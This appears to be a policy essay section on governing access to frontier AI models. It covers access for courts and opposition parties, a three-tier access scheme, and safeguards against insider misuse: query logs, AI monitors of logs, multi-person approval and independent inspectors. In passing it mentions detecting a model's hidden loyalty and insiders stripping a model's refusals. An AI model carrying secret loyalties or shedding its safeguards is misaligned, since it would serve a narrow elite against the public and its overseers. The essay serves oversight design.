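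Some groups need access because they keep powerful people in check. A court may need an expert with a strong model to test evidence that the government found with AI. Independent researchers may need a strong model to detect a hidden loyalty that weaker models would miss. An opposition party may need one to examine a complicated bill before the vote, or to compete in an election against a government with excellent AI. Under a comparable rule for American broadcasters, a station that gives airtime to one candidate must generally offer rivals the same opportunity.

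Giving these groups access would weaken the premise that nobody can check an elite, but only if they could use the models in private. Trusted-access programs usually keep customers' data and let people review suspicious requests. An opposition party would be unwise to plan its campaign on a system whose operator could read the plans, especially if the government could pressure that operator. An election commission or court could run the model on separate computers. The government of the day should not choose who qualifies for access.

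Allied countries would need a different guarantee, because the directive of June 12 made no exception for them. A treaty could promise them notice and continued access for purposes such as protecting hospitals. But no outside body could force the United States to keep that promise in a crisis, so allies would still want their own models.

### Access by tiers

A more systematic scheme comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They would divide AI systems into three tiers:

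- AI for Learning would have deliberately limited abilities. Anyone could use it, even anonymously, and download it.
- AI for Exploration would serve researchers, developers and businesses. The stronger the system, the stricter the checks on users' identity and activity.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full records of use. Nobody could publish its parameters.

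A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer couldn't put a powerful agent in the learning tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, to define the tiers and oversee access. They would also require that auditors have access to systems in the upper two tiers.

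Independent oversight would address the complaint that AI companies choose winners. But the scheme is designed to narrow access as capability rises, which could make the access gap permanent. Individuals can now buy access to models at or near the frontier, such as Claude Fable 5.2, but under the scheme they would probably have to work for a vetted organisation to use them. The tiers govern access outside the developer, so they wouldn't by themselves restrict its staff. The scheme would be less likely to entrench an elite if regulators had to move each model to a more open tier after a fixed period unless they could show why it was still too dangerous.

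### Limits on what insiders may do

Even if access is allocated fairly, some people will get a model before others. Rules on use leave that gap in place but are meant to stop insiders from using it to gain control over others.

Logs are the simplest safeguard. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep continuous records of tests, incidents and changes to their models, which auditors could inspect. Charnock and colleagues list records of interactions with the models among the safeguards that companies could disclose. A log of staff queries could show whether someone had used a private model to study a political opponent or look for flaws in a rival's software. People are less likely to try this if they know an outsider may read the record.

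A person could not read all the queries. OpenAI's heaviest users each use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day, so another model would have to pick out the suspicious requests. The company might control that model too. It could also delete or rewrite log entries undetected unless it regularly sent an outside body a copy of the log, or at least a digital fingerprint of it.

Logs of AI use can also give more power to the executives they are meant to restrain. Executives who can read every query can see which engineer has asked about whistleblower law or searched for evidence of wrongdoing. Staff are currently among the strongest checks on a company's leaders, and this surveillance could silence them. Auditors, rather than managers, should therefore control access to the most sensitive records.

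A rule requiring several people's approval would suit rare but dangerous actions, such as removing a model's refusals, changing its loyalties or assigning thousands of agents to a secret project. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of approving an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1%. But if all three do what the chief executive wants, the extra approvals add no protection. At least one reviewer should therefore be an outsider whom the company's executives can't dismiss. The rule should cover only a short list of actions, because reviewers who received too many requests would start approving them out of habit.

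People who can change the rules are the hardest to restrain. A chief executive's queries should go into the same log as everyone else's, and no single executive should be able to switch off the monitoring. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what internal models can do or how the company uses them. These penalties work only if someone discovers the violation, so whistleblowers need protection. California's protection covers employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, but an engineer on another team who found that executives were using a model against a critic might not qualify.

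Governments need the same limits. A president with a private AI adviser should have to keep records of its use, and officials should need a court's approval before using AI to search citizens' data for crimes. Legislators and judges would have to enforce these rules against a president who controls the agencies and can classify the evidence. To do so, they would need inspectors with security clearances whom the president could not dismiss. The inspectors would need their own access to the model so that they didn't have to rely on the adviser's operators to explain what it had done.
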